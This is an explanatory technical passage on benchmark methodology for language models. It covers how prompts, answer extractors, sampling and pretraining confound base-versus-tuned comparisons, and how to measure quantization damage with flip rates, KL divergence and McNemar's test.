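An evaluator can separate formatting errors from wrong answers by scoring the same outputs with and without the format requirement. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* while training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics. That model was already instruction-tuned, so the results show what further training adds. After a short run, the share of outputs with the right answer in the required wrapper rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, while accuracy regardless of format changed much less. A further 2,000 steps raised accuracy regardless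 of format from 30.0% to 40.8%. These figures are all multiples of 1/120, so the test probably had 120 problems, which would make the later gain 13 problems.

The same researchers looked at 29 GSM8K problems that the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with greedy decoding but got right after reinforcement learning. The base model solved each at least once in 64 samples, and its average success rate was 23.5%, which is too high for lucky guesses to explain. On these problems, training mostly made the model more likely to write solutions it could already produce.

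### Eight pairs of models, twenty attempts

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compares eight base models, ranging from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters, with their instruction-tuned versions. The researchers measured pass@20 and graded MATH-500 with a standard rule-based grader and with Math-Verify, the symbolic checker. The table gives the tuned model's score minus the base model's, in percentage points, so a negative number means the base model did better.

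| Model | GSM8K, no examples | GSM8K, eight examples | MATH-500, standard grader | MATH-500, Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | −1.7 | +2.6 | +3.0 | +5.2 |
| SmolLM-3B | −14.5 | −3.2 | +14.2 | +11.6 |
| Llama3-3B | +5.2 | +7.4 | +38.2 | +30.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | −29.7 | +3.1 | −12.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | −30.7 | +1.2 | −10.8 | −0.8 |
| Llama3-70B | −32.7 | −3.9 | +7.2 | +3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −26.7 | −1.3 | +5.4 | +3.4 |
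| Kimi-K2 | −31.2 | −2.1 | +0.4 | −0.4 |

With eight examples on GSM8K, the Llama3-70B base model scores 95.4% and the tuned version 91.5%. Without examples, the base model gets 90.8%, but the tuned version falls to 58.2%. Across eight pairs of base and tuned models, the base model leads in seven when no examples are given. It leads in only four when examples are included, and by no more than four points.

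On MATH-500, small models gain a lot from tuning. Llama3-3B rises from 29.0% to 67.2%, and SmolLM-3B gains 14 points. For larger models, the result depends on the grader. With the standard grader, the base Qwen3-14B leads its tuned version by 10.8 points. Math-Verify lowers the base model's score by 3.6 points and raises the tuned model's by 6.4, which cuts the lead to 0.8. For Kimi-K2, the leading version changes with the grader, but the two are effectively tied because each lead is only two problems out of 500.

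### Unequal sampling and a suspicious ceiling

To test whether tuned models stay ahead when base models get a stronger sampling method, Munjal and colleagues treated the two kinds of model differently. They sampled the base models with Wang and Zhou's method, which starts each output with a different first token. A small language model then extracted the first final answer and ignored any text after it. The tuned models produced 20 ordinary samples at a temperature of 0.05 and had to return their reasoning and answer as JSON.

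If a model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, a temperature of 0.05 cuts the second to 0.03%. Outputs then differ only where tokens are nearly tied, so a tuned model's 20 samples will be mostly alike and its pass@20 will be close to its single-attempt score. The base models, however, got 20 different starts. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that a higher temperature improves pass@k at large k, and therefore advises caution in interpreting pass@k.

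Unequal sampling can't explain the whole zero-shot deficit, because a good tuned model should solve most of GSM8K on the first try. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B scored 93% in one attempt in Verma's zero-shot runs, but here it scores 67.9% in twenty attempts. The tuned Qwen3-14B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi-K2 also score between 67% and 70%, while the tuned Qwen3-0.6B scores 84.8%. A trillion-parameter model is surely not worse at school arithmetic than one with 0.6 billion parameters, so something in the pipeline, perhaps the JSON requirement, probably discarded about a quarter of the larger models' correct answers. With eight examples, the four larger models all score above 95%.

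JSON could also have affected MATH-500 scores. In JSON, `\f` stands for a page break. If a model writes `\frac{1}{4}` without doubling the backslash, the parser turns the answer into a page break followed by `rac{1}{4}`, and some graders will mark it wrong. This might partly explain why the larger Qwen3 models' scores depend so much on the grader.

The small models' large gains on MATH-500 are more convincing because the sampling favored the base models. The gains could still come partly from better form or better reasoning habits.

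The study also tested whether the benefits of tuning carry over to clinical calculations, using the MedCalc benchmark. Without examples, base models led in six of the eight pairs, by up to 33 points. The two largest gaps are for SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B, but the published scores for these two base models are identical in six of the seven categories, so at least one row is probably a copying error. The researchers also report that tuned models do much worse on Math-Perturb Hard, which alters MATH problems so that the usual solution no longer works. They take this to mean that tuning gains are brittle, but they give no base model scores for this test, so base models might drop just as much.

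Even with equal sampling, pass@20 would not measure how accurate a model is for a user who takes its first answer. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) compares two models that both have a pass@1 of 50%. If one solves every problem half the time, its pass@20 is almost 100%, but if the other always solves the same half of the problems, its pass@20 stays at 50%.

In *Reachability Is Not Realization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) call a question "realized" if the model's default procedure answers it correctly, and "reachable" if a specified search finds the answer within a fixed budget. They recommend reporting both measures under matched conditions. Munjal and colleagues in effect compared what base models can reach with what tuned models realize.

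### Training on the test task

The difference between base and tuned models also depends on what the base model has already practiced. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied this with 56 base models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They compared models trained before and after November 2023, when technical reports began to mention instruction data and question formats in pretraining. To adjust for the computing power used in pretraining, they fitted

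accuracy = floor + α·max(0, log C − c₀) + θ·N

where C is the pretraining compute, c₀ is the point at which scores begin to rise above the floor, α is how fast they rise, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ is then the average advantage of newer models at equal compute. The researchers estimate C as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, which for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens is 8.4 × 10²² operations.

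In one study, newer models led older models by 19.1 points on GSM8K and 7.3 points on MMLU. The study then tuned every model on the same data, about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K and 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU. The older models gained far more from the tuning, and the lead shrank to half a point on each test, which was no longer statistically significant.

They also created such a lead on purpose by tuning copies of the older models on the same kinds of data. The copies beat the originals by 22.3 points on GSM8K, but the lead was only 0.6 points after they tuned both groups.

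Training on 600,000 problems could have taught all the models the same mathematics, although it didn't remove every difference, since models with more pretraining compute still scored higher. It would remove a lead that came from practice on word problems, but also one that came from a larger amount of ordinary mathematical text in pretraining. The GSM8K result therefore can't show that newer models had practiced on word problems in particular.

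The multiple-choice results are easier to interpret. On ARC-Challenge, newer models led by 0.1 points with cloze scoring and 12.0 points with lettered scoring. On MMLU, they led by 0.8 points with cloze scoring and about 7 with lettered scoring. The questions were the same under both methods, so newer models must have been better at answering with letters, not at science or history.

### What the label "base" means

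Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues included only models that were labeled as pretrained and whose technical reports mention no fine-tuning. Even so, the pretraining data for Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP Neo included instruction data, and StableLM 2's included some text rewritten to look more like question answering. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their data mixtures partly by how well small test models did on benchmarks. A "base" model is therefore one whose developer had not yet started a separate tuning stage, and it may already have practiced following instructions or answering questions.

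The measured gain from instruction tuning depends partly on when a developer trains on worked problems. Suppose two developers use the same data overall, and both produce a tuned model that scores 85% on GSM8K. One includes the worked problems in mid-training, and its base model scores 80%. The other saves them for instruction tuning, and its base model scores 45%. Tuning seems to add 5 points in the first case and 40 in the second, though the final models score the same.

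Rankings of base models have the same problem. As released, every model in the Pythia family scored at the floor on MMLU and GSM8K, well below Qwen 1.5. After the same tuning, scores in both families followed about the same trend as compute increased. Differences in earlier training on similar tasks may also help explain why base scores in the BOSE study were poor predictors of how similar models ranked after tuning.

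Equal tuning requires training data for each task, which many benchmarks lack. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) instead uses two stages of reinforcement learning. The model first learns the format from one example, then trains on the benchmark's questions with its own most common answer as the target. On reasoning tasks, this largely closed the gap between fine-tuned models and their base models. Because the method changes the weights, it measures how easily a base model can catch up rather than how well it performs as released.

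### Base scores in reinforcement-learning papers

If a paper understates the base model's score, any training method will seem to add more than it does. In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely read papers on reinforcement learning. Most of the papers reported base scores well below those from official releases or standardized tests, and in several cases the trained model scored below a properly measured base model. The suspected causes include prompts without examples, poor answer extraction, unsuitable temperatures and low token limits.

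One of the papers, *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards for correct answers and, as a control, with random rewards. The base model scored about 49% on MATH-500. Rewards for correct answers added 28.8 points, and random rewards added 21.4. But *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured 64.3% for the same base model. If the scores after training are right, the gains shrink to about 14 and 6 points.

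That correction may go too far. A reader commenting on the essay's forum version, *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM*, pointed out that a better evaluation pipeline might also raise the trained model's score by 15 points. The essayists agreed that retesting every model the same way would be better, but said the papers had not released their trained models.

Hochlehnert and colleagues retested other trained models this way and found gains that were smaller than reported but still substantial. The table gives MATH-500 scores averaged over three runs.

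| Base model | Base | After reinforcement learning | Developer's instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 51.7 | 73.5 | 74.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64.3 | 76.5 to 79.4 (three models) | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.3 | 12.0 | 57.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.6 | 77.9 and 83.9 | 77.1 |

Reinforcement learning adds 12 to 15 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but some of the gains on small tests may not generalize. LIMR, one of the three models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, beats the base model by 10 points on the 2024 AIME but scores a point lower than it on the 2025 AIME.

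Even these base scores may be too low. Liu and colleagues got 69.0% from Qwen2.5-Math-7B by prompting it with only the question, almost five points more. The 3.3% for Qwen2.5-1.5B looks particularly doubtful. In a separate study, Lyu found that nearly all of this model's outputs ran to the token limit. A similar failure here would mean the 54-point gain greatly overstates the effect of instruction tuning.

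A different prompt can have nearly as large an effect as training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the Spurious Rewards team, reports that putting meaningless placeholder text, like that used in page layouts, in the prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 19.4% on MATH-500 over Qwen's default prompt, without any training. This is close to the 21.4 points gained by training with random rewards, though that training started from a different prompt.

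### How much of the gain is the extractor?

Lyu (2026) measured how much the form of answers contributes to score gains from training by scoring the same outputs with different answer extractors. The main result compares four 7-billion-parameter base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, using multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics, such as MMLU. With extractors copied from public code, the trained models scored an average of 22.5 points higher. With a single extractor that accepted a stated answer with or without a box, the gain was 4.0 points, so 82% of the apparent gain came from form. Lyu also had two language models read a sample of the outputs, with a third to settle disagreements, which gave a share of 77%.

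The choice of extractor could turn a gain into a loss. On 500 ARC-Challenge questions, training seemed to raise Qwen2.5-7B's score by 30.6 points with extractors that read only boxed answers, by 9.8 with Lyu's own extractor, and by 1.0 with one that also picked up letters in the text. With an extractor that looked for a line starting with "Answer:", the score fell by 1.8 points, because the trained model had switched to boxing its answers.

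These figures don't apply to every comparison. On GSM8K and MATH-500, both models put almost every readable answer in a box, so extractors that read only boxed answers showed almost no gain in form. Missing boxes probably can't explain the gains that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured, then. For a pair of 32-billion-parameter models trained with another method, form accounted for 2.1% of the gain, with a 95% interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. Lyu also chose the prompts and ran the extractors on benchmarks for which the extractors' developers hadn't used them, so the 82% is not a correction to any published score.

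Reinforcement learning can also produce gains far too large to come from the form of the answers alone, even from a very low base score. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B on synthetic problems in the style of GSM8K. After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, the model gained only 0.4 points from rewards for correct answers. After 3.9 trillion tokens, it still scored only 2.5% before reinforcement learning, but gained 79.5 points on average. Random rewards added just 4.3 points, so training the model on its own outputs wasn't enough to produce the gain. Pretraining had clearly prepared the later checkpoint to learn the task quickly, though we can't tell from the scores alone how many of the problems it could already solve.

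### Weaker tuning can give better few-shot scores

Instruction tuning can also lower a model's scores. İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, tested models partway between base and tuned by mixing their weights:

mixed weight = base weight + λ × (tuned weight − base weight)

The weights of the two models can be blended in a proportion λ, where λ = 0 gives the base model and λ = 1 gives the tuned one. If a weight is 0.20 in the base model and 0.28 in the tuned one, λ = 0.5 gives 0.24. The experiments covered nine values of λ on 18 pairs of models, with solved examples in the prompt. They used 21 classic language tasks, such as classification and finding answers in a passage.

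For all 18 pairs, the best score came at a λ below 1, and for 17 of them a mixture beat both the base and the tuned model. Llama-3 8B scored 59.4% as a base model, 58.3% after tuning and 61.9% halfway between. Most improvements over the better of the two models were 0.5 to 2.5 points. The researchers picked the best of nine λ values on the same tests, so some of the smaller improvements may be luck. The base model beat the tuned one in nine pairs and lost in the other nine.

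The mixtures that did best on these tasks were worse at open-ended requests. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a model judges which of two replies is better, the Llama-3 8B mixture halfway between the base and fully tuned versions had a win rate 15.8 percentage points lower than the fully tuned version. Larger models could often still follow instructions nearly as well with slightly weaker tuning.

The study doesn't explain why full tuning hurts. Chatty replies that are hard to parse may be one cause, but they can't affect the tasks scored by comparing probabilities. A plain few-shot prompt may also understate what a tuned model can do, just as a bare instruction understates what a base model can do.

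### A fair comparison

Any single prompt will suit either the base model or the tuned one better, so a fair comparison needs two protocols. In the first, each model gets the prompt, temperature and token limit that work best for it. The evaluator chooses these settings on held-out problems and puts the same effort into finding them for each model. In the second, both models get the same sampling settings and the same prompt, usually the plain layout with solved examples.

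*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that longer example solutions generally raised base models' scores on MATH-500, but that on harder problems examples can keep the reasoning too short. For those problems, its developers use no examples and count successes over many attempts. If an evaluator gives the base model many attempts, the tuned model should get the same number, at a temperature that makes its outputs vary. For small tests such as the AIME, Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs per model.

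Both protocols should use the same extraction rule for both models, and the rule should be able to extract an answer stated in any common form. Lyu recommends naming the extractor, reporting how often it finds an answer in the base model's outputs, and re-scoring the stored outputs with a second extractor.

The models from the start of this section might then give these invented results on GSM8K:

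| Comparison | Base | Tuned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction prompt, strict match | 8% | 78% | 70 |
| Same outputs, tolerant extraction | 21% | 80% | 59 |
| Same plain layout with eight examples | 60% | 74% | 14 |
| Each model's own protocol | 62% | 84% | 22 |

Better extraction removes 11 points of the original gap, which came from how the answers were formatted. Giving each model its own protocol removes another 37, mostly because the base model now writes out solutions it could already produce. The remaining 22 points have a standard error of about 1.7, so they are not noise. The gap is smaller under the shared prompt because that prompt lowers the tuned model's score by ten points and the base model's by only two, so a reader who saw only that row would underestimate the tuned model.

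To find out how much of the 22-point gap comes from practice, the evaluator can tune both models on the same GSM8K training problems and test them again. If the base model then scores 76% and the instruction-tuned model 86%, 10 of the 22 points remain. These may reflect new ability, or the instruction-tuned model may still have had more practice than the extra tuning gave the base model. The evaluator can then sample the original base model many times on the problems that only the instruction-tuned model solves, and read its successful solutions to see how many of those problems it could already solve some of the time.

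## Comparing a quantized model with the full-precision original

Many people run open models in quantized form, with the weights stored in fewer bits, because the full-precision files don't fit in their computer's memory. To find out how much ability the model loses, an evaluator runs both versions on the same benchmark and subtracts the scores. The difference can be misleading, as it can between a base model and its tuned version, even though the two models here are nearly identical and get the same prompt and grader. Quantization can also change how a model lays out its answers, and the grader may then miss more correct solutions from one version than from the other.

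### How quantization works

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and developers usually release them in a 16-bit format. The simplest way to shrink them is rounding. The program takes a group of neighboring weights, often 32 or 128, and divides the range from the smallest to the largest into equal steps:

step = (largest − smallest)/(2ᵇ − 1)

where b is the number of bits. It then stores each weight as a whole number of steps above the smallest, and keeps the step size and the smallest value once per group.

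Suppose the weights in a group run from −0.30 to 0.45. With 4 bits, there are 15 steps of 0.05. A weight of 0.12 lies 8.4 steps above the smallest weight, so the program stores 8, and the model computes with 0.10. With 2 bits, there are three steps of 0.25, and the same weight becomes 0.20.

Better methods reduce the damage from rounding. GPTQ adjusts the weights to compensate for rounding errors, using a sample of text called calibration data. AWQ rescales the weights to reduce the rounding error in the most influential ones. Some methods also round the activations, the intermediate values the model computes as it runs. This is harder because a few activations can be 100 times larger than the average, which stretches the range that the rounded values must cover.

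A carefully quantized 4-bit model often loses very little accuracy. Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, tested the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. With GPTQ, its score went from 82.8% to 82.9% on GSM8K and from 67.3% to 67.1% on HumanEval. With AWQ, the HumanEval score fell to 63.0%. Many of the grading errors described so far are much larger than a few points, so even a small shift in those errors can hide the effect of quantization.

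### When the grading error changes too

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, write the problem as

measured change = true change + change in the instrument's error

For GSM8K, the instrument is the pipeline of prompt, stopping rule and grader. In the notation of the earlier score formula, with o for the original and q for the quantized model, their full version is

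measured change = (r_o − f_o)(c_q − c_o) + (r_q − r_o)·c_q + (f_q − f_o)(1 − c_q)

As before, c is the share of problems solved, and r and f are the shares of solved and unsolved problems that get credit. If r and f are the same for both models, only the first term remains. The measured change then has the right sign, as long as the grader is better than chance, but is too small. If r or f differs between the models, the other two terms can produce a measured change where there is no real one, or reverse the sign of a real one.

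Suppose a base model solves 50% of GSM8K and the grader credits 30% of its correct solutions, with f at zero. The score is 15%. After quantization, the model solves only 45%, but it writes the answer marker more often, so the grader credits 50% of its correct solutions and the score rises to 22.5%. In the formula, the real loss contributes 0.3 × (−5) = −1.5 points and the change in r contributes 0.2 × 45 = +9 points. An evaluator who saw only the scores would report that quantization had improved the model by 7.5 points. If r had stayed at 30%, the score would have fallen to 13.5%, a drop of less than a third of the real loss.

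Abbas and colleagues found a real case of this in SmolLM2-1.7B. They used 2,000 items from HaluEval, which asks a model to choose between a correct answer and a made-up one. The table shows how 4-bit quantization changed the model's accuracy under four scoring rules.

| Scoring rule | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Cloze, average log-probability per token | +9.8 |
| Cloze, total log-probability | +0.8 |
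| Lettered, both option orders averaged | −7.3 |
| Lettered, original order | −13.6 |

All but the +0.8 are statistically significant. HaluEval's original order always lists the correct answer first, so a model that picks the first option less often after quantization will lose accuracy even if it knows just as much. This probably explains much of the difference between −13.6 and −7.3. Quantization to 4 bits significantly changed how often each of the eight tested models picked the first option.

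The disagreement extends beyond one model. Across 64 comparisons, the changes measured with cloze and lettered scoring had a correlation of only 0.10, although measurement noise would have allowed about 0.77. The researchers recommend using cloze scoring for small models, with more than one length adjustment, and accepting a change only if the results agree in sign and significance. Of ten changes that were significant with the average log-probability, only one was also significant in the same direction under both other cloze rules.

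All eight models are instruction-tuned and have fewer than two billion parameters, and the study includes neither GSM8K nor HumanEval. One test has written answers, which a program searches for phrases that signal a refusal. The program recorded a 4.7-point drop in refusals of harmful requests after 4-bit quantization. Correcting the figure with human labels reduced the estimated drop to 3.6 points.

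### Thirteen formats under two extraction rules

The two GSM8K extraction rules give an even clearer example. In *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, Kurt (2026) compared 13 quantized versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the 16-bit original (F16). The formats come from llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. In a format's name, the digit is the nominal number of bits, K marks a newer family of formats, and the last letter stands for small or medium. The last column gives the strict score divided by the flexible score, which is roughly the share of correct solutions that had the four hash signs.

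| Format | File size (GiB) | Flexible extract | Strict match | Strict/flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F16 | 15.0 | 77.6 | 24.6 | 32% |
| Q8_0 | 7.9 | 77.5 | 23.5 | 30% |
| Q5_0 | 5.2 | 79.1 | 37.7 | 48% |
| Q4_K_M | 4.6 | 77.4 | 14.5 | 19% |
| Q3_K_M | 3.7 | 73.2 | 9.9 | 13% |
| Q3_K_S | 3.4 | 68.3 | 22.1 | 32% |

Q3_K_S, the smallest file, ranks last of all 14 versions with flexible extract, as one would expect, but fifth with strict match, ahead of Q4_K_M and several 5-bit and 6-bit formats. Q3_K_M has the lowest strict-match score, yet it beats Q3_K_S by almost five points with flexible extract. Someone choosing a format by strict match would think Q4_K_M loses 10 of the original's 25 points, although the two have almost the same flexible-extract score.

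Q5_0 seems to gain 13 points with strict match. If flexible extract found every correct answer, then by the formula about half a point of this gain would come from a real improvement and the other 12.6 from more frequent hash signs. Even the half point could be noise, since each flexible score has a standard error of a little over one point.

The model's use of hash signs may be so unstable because it is instruction-tuned. Kurt used its chat template and five solved examples. If the model is about equally likely to end an answer with the examples' hash signs or in its own way, a slight change in the weights can switch the ending on hundreds of problems. A base model has a weaker tendency to use an ending of its own, so its strict scores should be more stable, but its flexible scores will fall if quantization makes it keep writing past the answer more often.

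The studies behind the GSM8K results for base models in the rest of this section report only one score for each precision, so they can't show how large this effect is. An evaluator who has stored the outputs can check it by scoring both versions with both rules. If the change depends heavily on the rule, the evaluator can hand-score a sample from each version, as in the earlier audit, to get a separate r for each.

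### How a floor hides damage

If a model already scores near zero, its score can't fall much, even when quantization does substantial damage. Suppose a base model solves 40% of GSM8K, but the grader credits only a tenth of its correct solutions, so it scores 4%, or 53 problems. If quantization lowers the share it solves to 30%, the score falls to 3%, or 40 problems. The model now solves a quarter fewer problems, but its score has dropped by only one point, which an evaluator could easily mistake for noise.

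Multiple choice has the same problem. Falcon-7B got 25% on ARC-Easy when scored on answer letters and 81% with cloze scoring, so it could lose most of its knowledge of school science in quantization and still get 25% with letters. A score at chance can also hide a large change in behavior. Abbas and colleagues found that 4-bit quantization made SmolLM2-360M, which was already at chance on ARC-Easy with letters, pick the first option 59.5 percentage points more often.

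A quantization test therefore needs a prompt and a scoring method that bring the original model well above the floor.

### Why "percent retained" misleads

Developers often report the quantized score as a percentage of the original score, under names such as "recovery" or "accuracy retained". On a free-response test this is reasonable. On multiple choice it gives the model credit for guessing. The remedy is to subtract the floor from both scores:

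retained = (quantized score − floor)/(original score − floor)

In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) quantized Llama-3.1-8B with GPTQ and tested it with five examples in the prompt. The table adds both percentages for MMLU, where the random-guessing floor is 25%, and only the plain percentage for GSM8K.

| Precision | MMLU | Retained, plain | Retained, above chance | GSM8K | Retained |
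|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 63.4 | 100% | 100% | 56.8 | 100% |
| 4-bit | 61.4 | 97% | 95% | 51.3 | 90% |
| 3-bit | 49.1 | 77% | 63% | 10.2 | 18% |
| 2-bit | 24.2 | 38% | −2% | 1.0 | 2% |

The 2-bit model's MMLU score is 38% of the full-precision model's. Random guessing would get 39%, so the 2-bit model retains none of the original's above-chance performance.

The correction works poorly when the original model scores close to chance, because the formula then divides by a very small number. The second version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard subtracts the chance score and rescales the rest to run from 0 to 100. On this scale, Kurtić and colleagues report 3.7 for the tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the science test GPQA and 5.7 for an 8-bit version, a "recovery" of 154%. In ordinary accuracy, the two scores are about 27.8% and 29.3%. The researchers warn that recovery is unreliable near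 random guessing. When the original is only a few points above chance, it is better to report the change in points with its margin of error.

Zhou and colleagues do not say outright whether their Llama-3.1-8B is the base model, but it probably is. They use the suffixes "Instruct" and "it" for the tuned Mistral and Gemma models, but give Llama no such suffix. The 16-bit score is also consistent with a base model, because it is about 20 points lower than the score Kurt got from the instruction-tuned version, also with five examples.

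Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 51.3% to 10.2%, a much steeper drop than on MMLU. Errors that compound over several steps could explain the difference. In a five-step problem, accuracy per step would have to drop from about 88% at 16 bits to 63% at 3 bits to produce these scores. The 3-bit model might also have stopped writing its answers in the expected form, and checking its outputs is the only way to tell how much that contributed.

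Kurt's 3-bit formats lost only 4 to 9 points, but this doesn't show that tuned models are more robust to quantization. llama.cpp stores some parts of the model at higher precision, so Q3_K_M averages about 4.0 bits per weight and Q3_K_S about 3.6. The quantization methods also differ, so two "3-bit" models may be very different.

### Is the collapse at 2 bits real?

A GSM8K score of 1.0% is low enough to be suspicious, and Zhou and colleagues ran several of the checks it calls for. They read failed outputs and found meaningless numbers and repeated loops, so a different extraction rule couldn't have found solutions there. The median output grew from 77 tokens to 151, and the failed ones typically ran to the length limit.

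A continuous measure, the right answer's rank among all tokens by probability, gave the same result on simple factual sentences such as "The capital of France is". At 4 bits, the right answer usually slipped a few places but stayed near the top. At 2 bits, it fell to a rank in the thousands, and the model wrote common words such as "the" instead.

They also tested whether the damage could be undone without retraining, using 2,116 facts that the 16-bit model completed correctly and the 4-bit model got wrong. Storing just the first two layers at 8 bits, which raises the average to 4.25 bits, recovered 68% of them. Some of these would have come back under any change in the rounding, because the facts were chosen as ones that a particular 4-bit version got wrong. A 4-bit version made with AWQ, with no repair, got 28% of the same facts right. The repair recovered far more, so many of the lost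 facts must still have been in the 4-bit model. No such repair worked at 2 bits. Rounding only the first two layers to 2 bits, with the other 30 at full precision, lost 58% of the facts that had survived 4-bit quantization.

The 4-bit model therefore fails on some questions it has the knowledge to answer, like a base model with a poor prompt. The 2-bit model's low score reflects a real loss of capability.

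### Flips

Quantization may change many individual answers even when it barely changes the score. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) call an item a flip if quantization changes its answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They tested the Llama2-70B base model and its chat version on GSM8K with eight examples in the prompt, using the 8-bit and 4-bit settings of the bitsandbytes library. The counts in the table follow from the published scores and flip rates.

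| Model | Score | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 16-bit | 54.6 | | | |
| Base, 8-bit | 54.3 | 96 | 92 | 14.3% |
| Base, 4-bit | 52.5 | 136 | 108 | 18.5% |
| Chat, 16-bit | 43.3 | | | |
| Chat, 8-bit | 42.6 | 87 | 78 | 12.5% |
| Chat, 4-bit | 44.2 | 115 | 127 | 18.3% |

The 8-bit base model solves only four fewer problems than the original, but the two models get different results on 188. Written solutions are especially prone to such differences because one changed word early on can lead to a different calculation.

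Losses and gains nearly cancel, even though a right answer on a four-option test can change to any of three wrong ones, while a wrong answer has only one right option to change to. Dutta and colleagues explain this with the margin, the gap in probability between a model's top two options. A small disturbance is more likely to change an answer with a small margin, and wrong answers tend to have smaller margins. For Llama2-70B chat on MMLU, the average margin was 0.76 for right answers and 0.43 for wrong ones. After 4-bit quantization, the model changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. It had been right on 63% of the questions, so it lost 3.2 points. It gained back 2.4, so about half of the changed wrong answers must have become right. That is more than the third expected by chance, presumably because the right option was often the model's second choice.

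The researchers argue that flips matter even when accuracy holds, because users want the quantized model to behave like the original. When GPT-4 judged the models in open conversation, every quantized version of Llama2-70B chat scored lower than the original. But most quantized versions of the 13B chat model scored about the same or higher, despite more flips on MMLU. The flip rate measures how much two models differ, and judging which is better requires other evidence.

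Some flips also have little to do with lost precision. bitsandbytes' 8-bit method, LLM.int8(), rounds activations as well as weights, and Abbas and colleagues found that a model's answers under this method depend on which other questions are in the same batch. Rearranging the batches changed 0.8% to 6.4% of the 8-bit models' choices, but at most 0.6% of the 16-bit models' choices. For each of the six 8-bit models tested, rearranging the batches changed 57% to 119% as many choices as quantization had appeared to change. Answers from the 4-bit format they tested, which rounds only the weights, barely depended on the batch. In the MMLU results for Llama2 base models, rounding only the weights to 8 bits flipped 0.4% to 0.7% of answers, while LLM.int8() flipped 1.7% to 5.4%.

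An evaluator should use the same batches for both versions, or process one question at a time. Running the original twice with different batches gives a baseline flip rate.

### Perplexity can hide the same changes

Developers also compare quantized models by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Lower is better, and the measure is closely related to bits per byte. Because perplexity depends on an average, gains on some tokens can cancel losses on others. Suppose the original gives the correct token a probability of 50% at each of two positions, and the quantized model gives it 80% at one and 31.25% at the other. The product of the two probabilities is 0.25 for both models, so their perplexity is the same. In Kurt's study, three 5-bit formats each have a perplexity of 7.43 on encyclopedia text, but their flexible GSM8K scores are 79.1%, 78.5% and 75.7%.

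The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, avoids the cancellation. At each position it compares the two models' full probability distributions:

KL = Σ p·log(p/q)

where p is the original's probability for a token, q is the quantized model's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. It is zero only if the distributions are identical, and otherwise positive, so differences at two positions can't offset each other. On MMLU, its rank correlation with the flip rate was 0.98. Because it doesn't depend on any answer being right, it also works when both models score at the floor. Like the flip rate, it measures difference and not loss.

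### Testing whether a drop is real

The two versions answer the same questions. Those that both get right or both get wrong don't show which version is better, so McNemar's test uses only the flips, the questions that just one version gets right. If quantization had no overall effect on accuracy, each flip would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. The test computes how often a fair coin, tossed once per flip, would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

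Suppose a base model loses four HumanEval problems after quantization and gains one. Its score falls by three problems, or 1.8 points. With five coin tosses there are 32 equally likely sequences, and six of them have at least four losses. Doubling this to allow for an equally uneven split in the other direction gives

p = 2 × 6/32 = 0.375

Luck alone would produce a split at least this uneven more than a third of the time, so the drop is no evidence of damage. Even five losses and no gains would give p = 0.0625. On HumanEval, the smallest drop that would give a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05 is six losses and no gains, or 3.7 points.

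For the 4-bit Llama2-70B base model, 136 losses against 108 gains give p ≈ 0.08. A drop of 2.1 points on all 1,319 GSM8K problems is thus suggestive but could still be luck. Pairing helps a good deal here. Treating the two scores as independent would give the difference a standard error of 1.9 points, while the flips give

√(flips)/n = √244/1,319 = 1.2 points

The same reasoning shows how large a test has to be. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of δ at the 5% level, an evaluator needs about

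n = 7.85·d/δ²

items, where d is the flip rate. For a drop of 2 points (δ = 0.02):

| Flip rate | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 1,000 |
| 10% | about 2,000 |
| 18.5% | about 3,600 |

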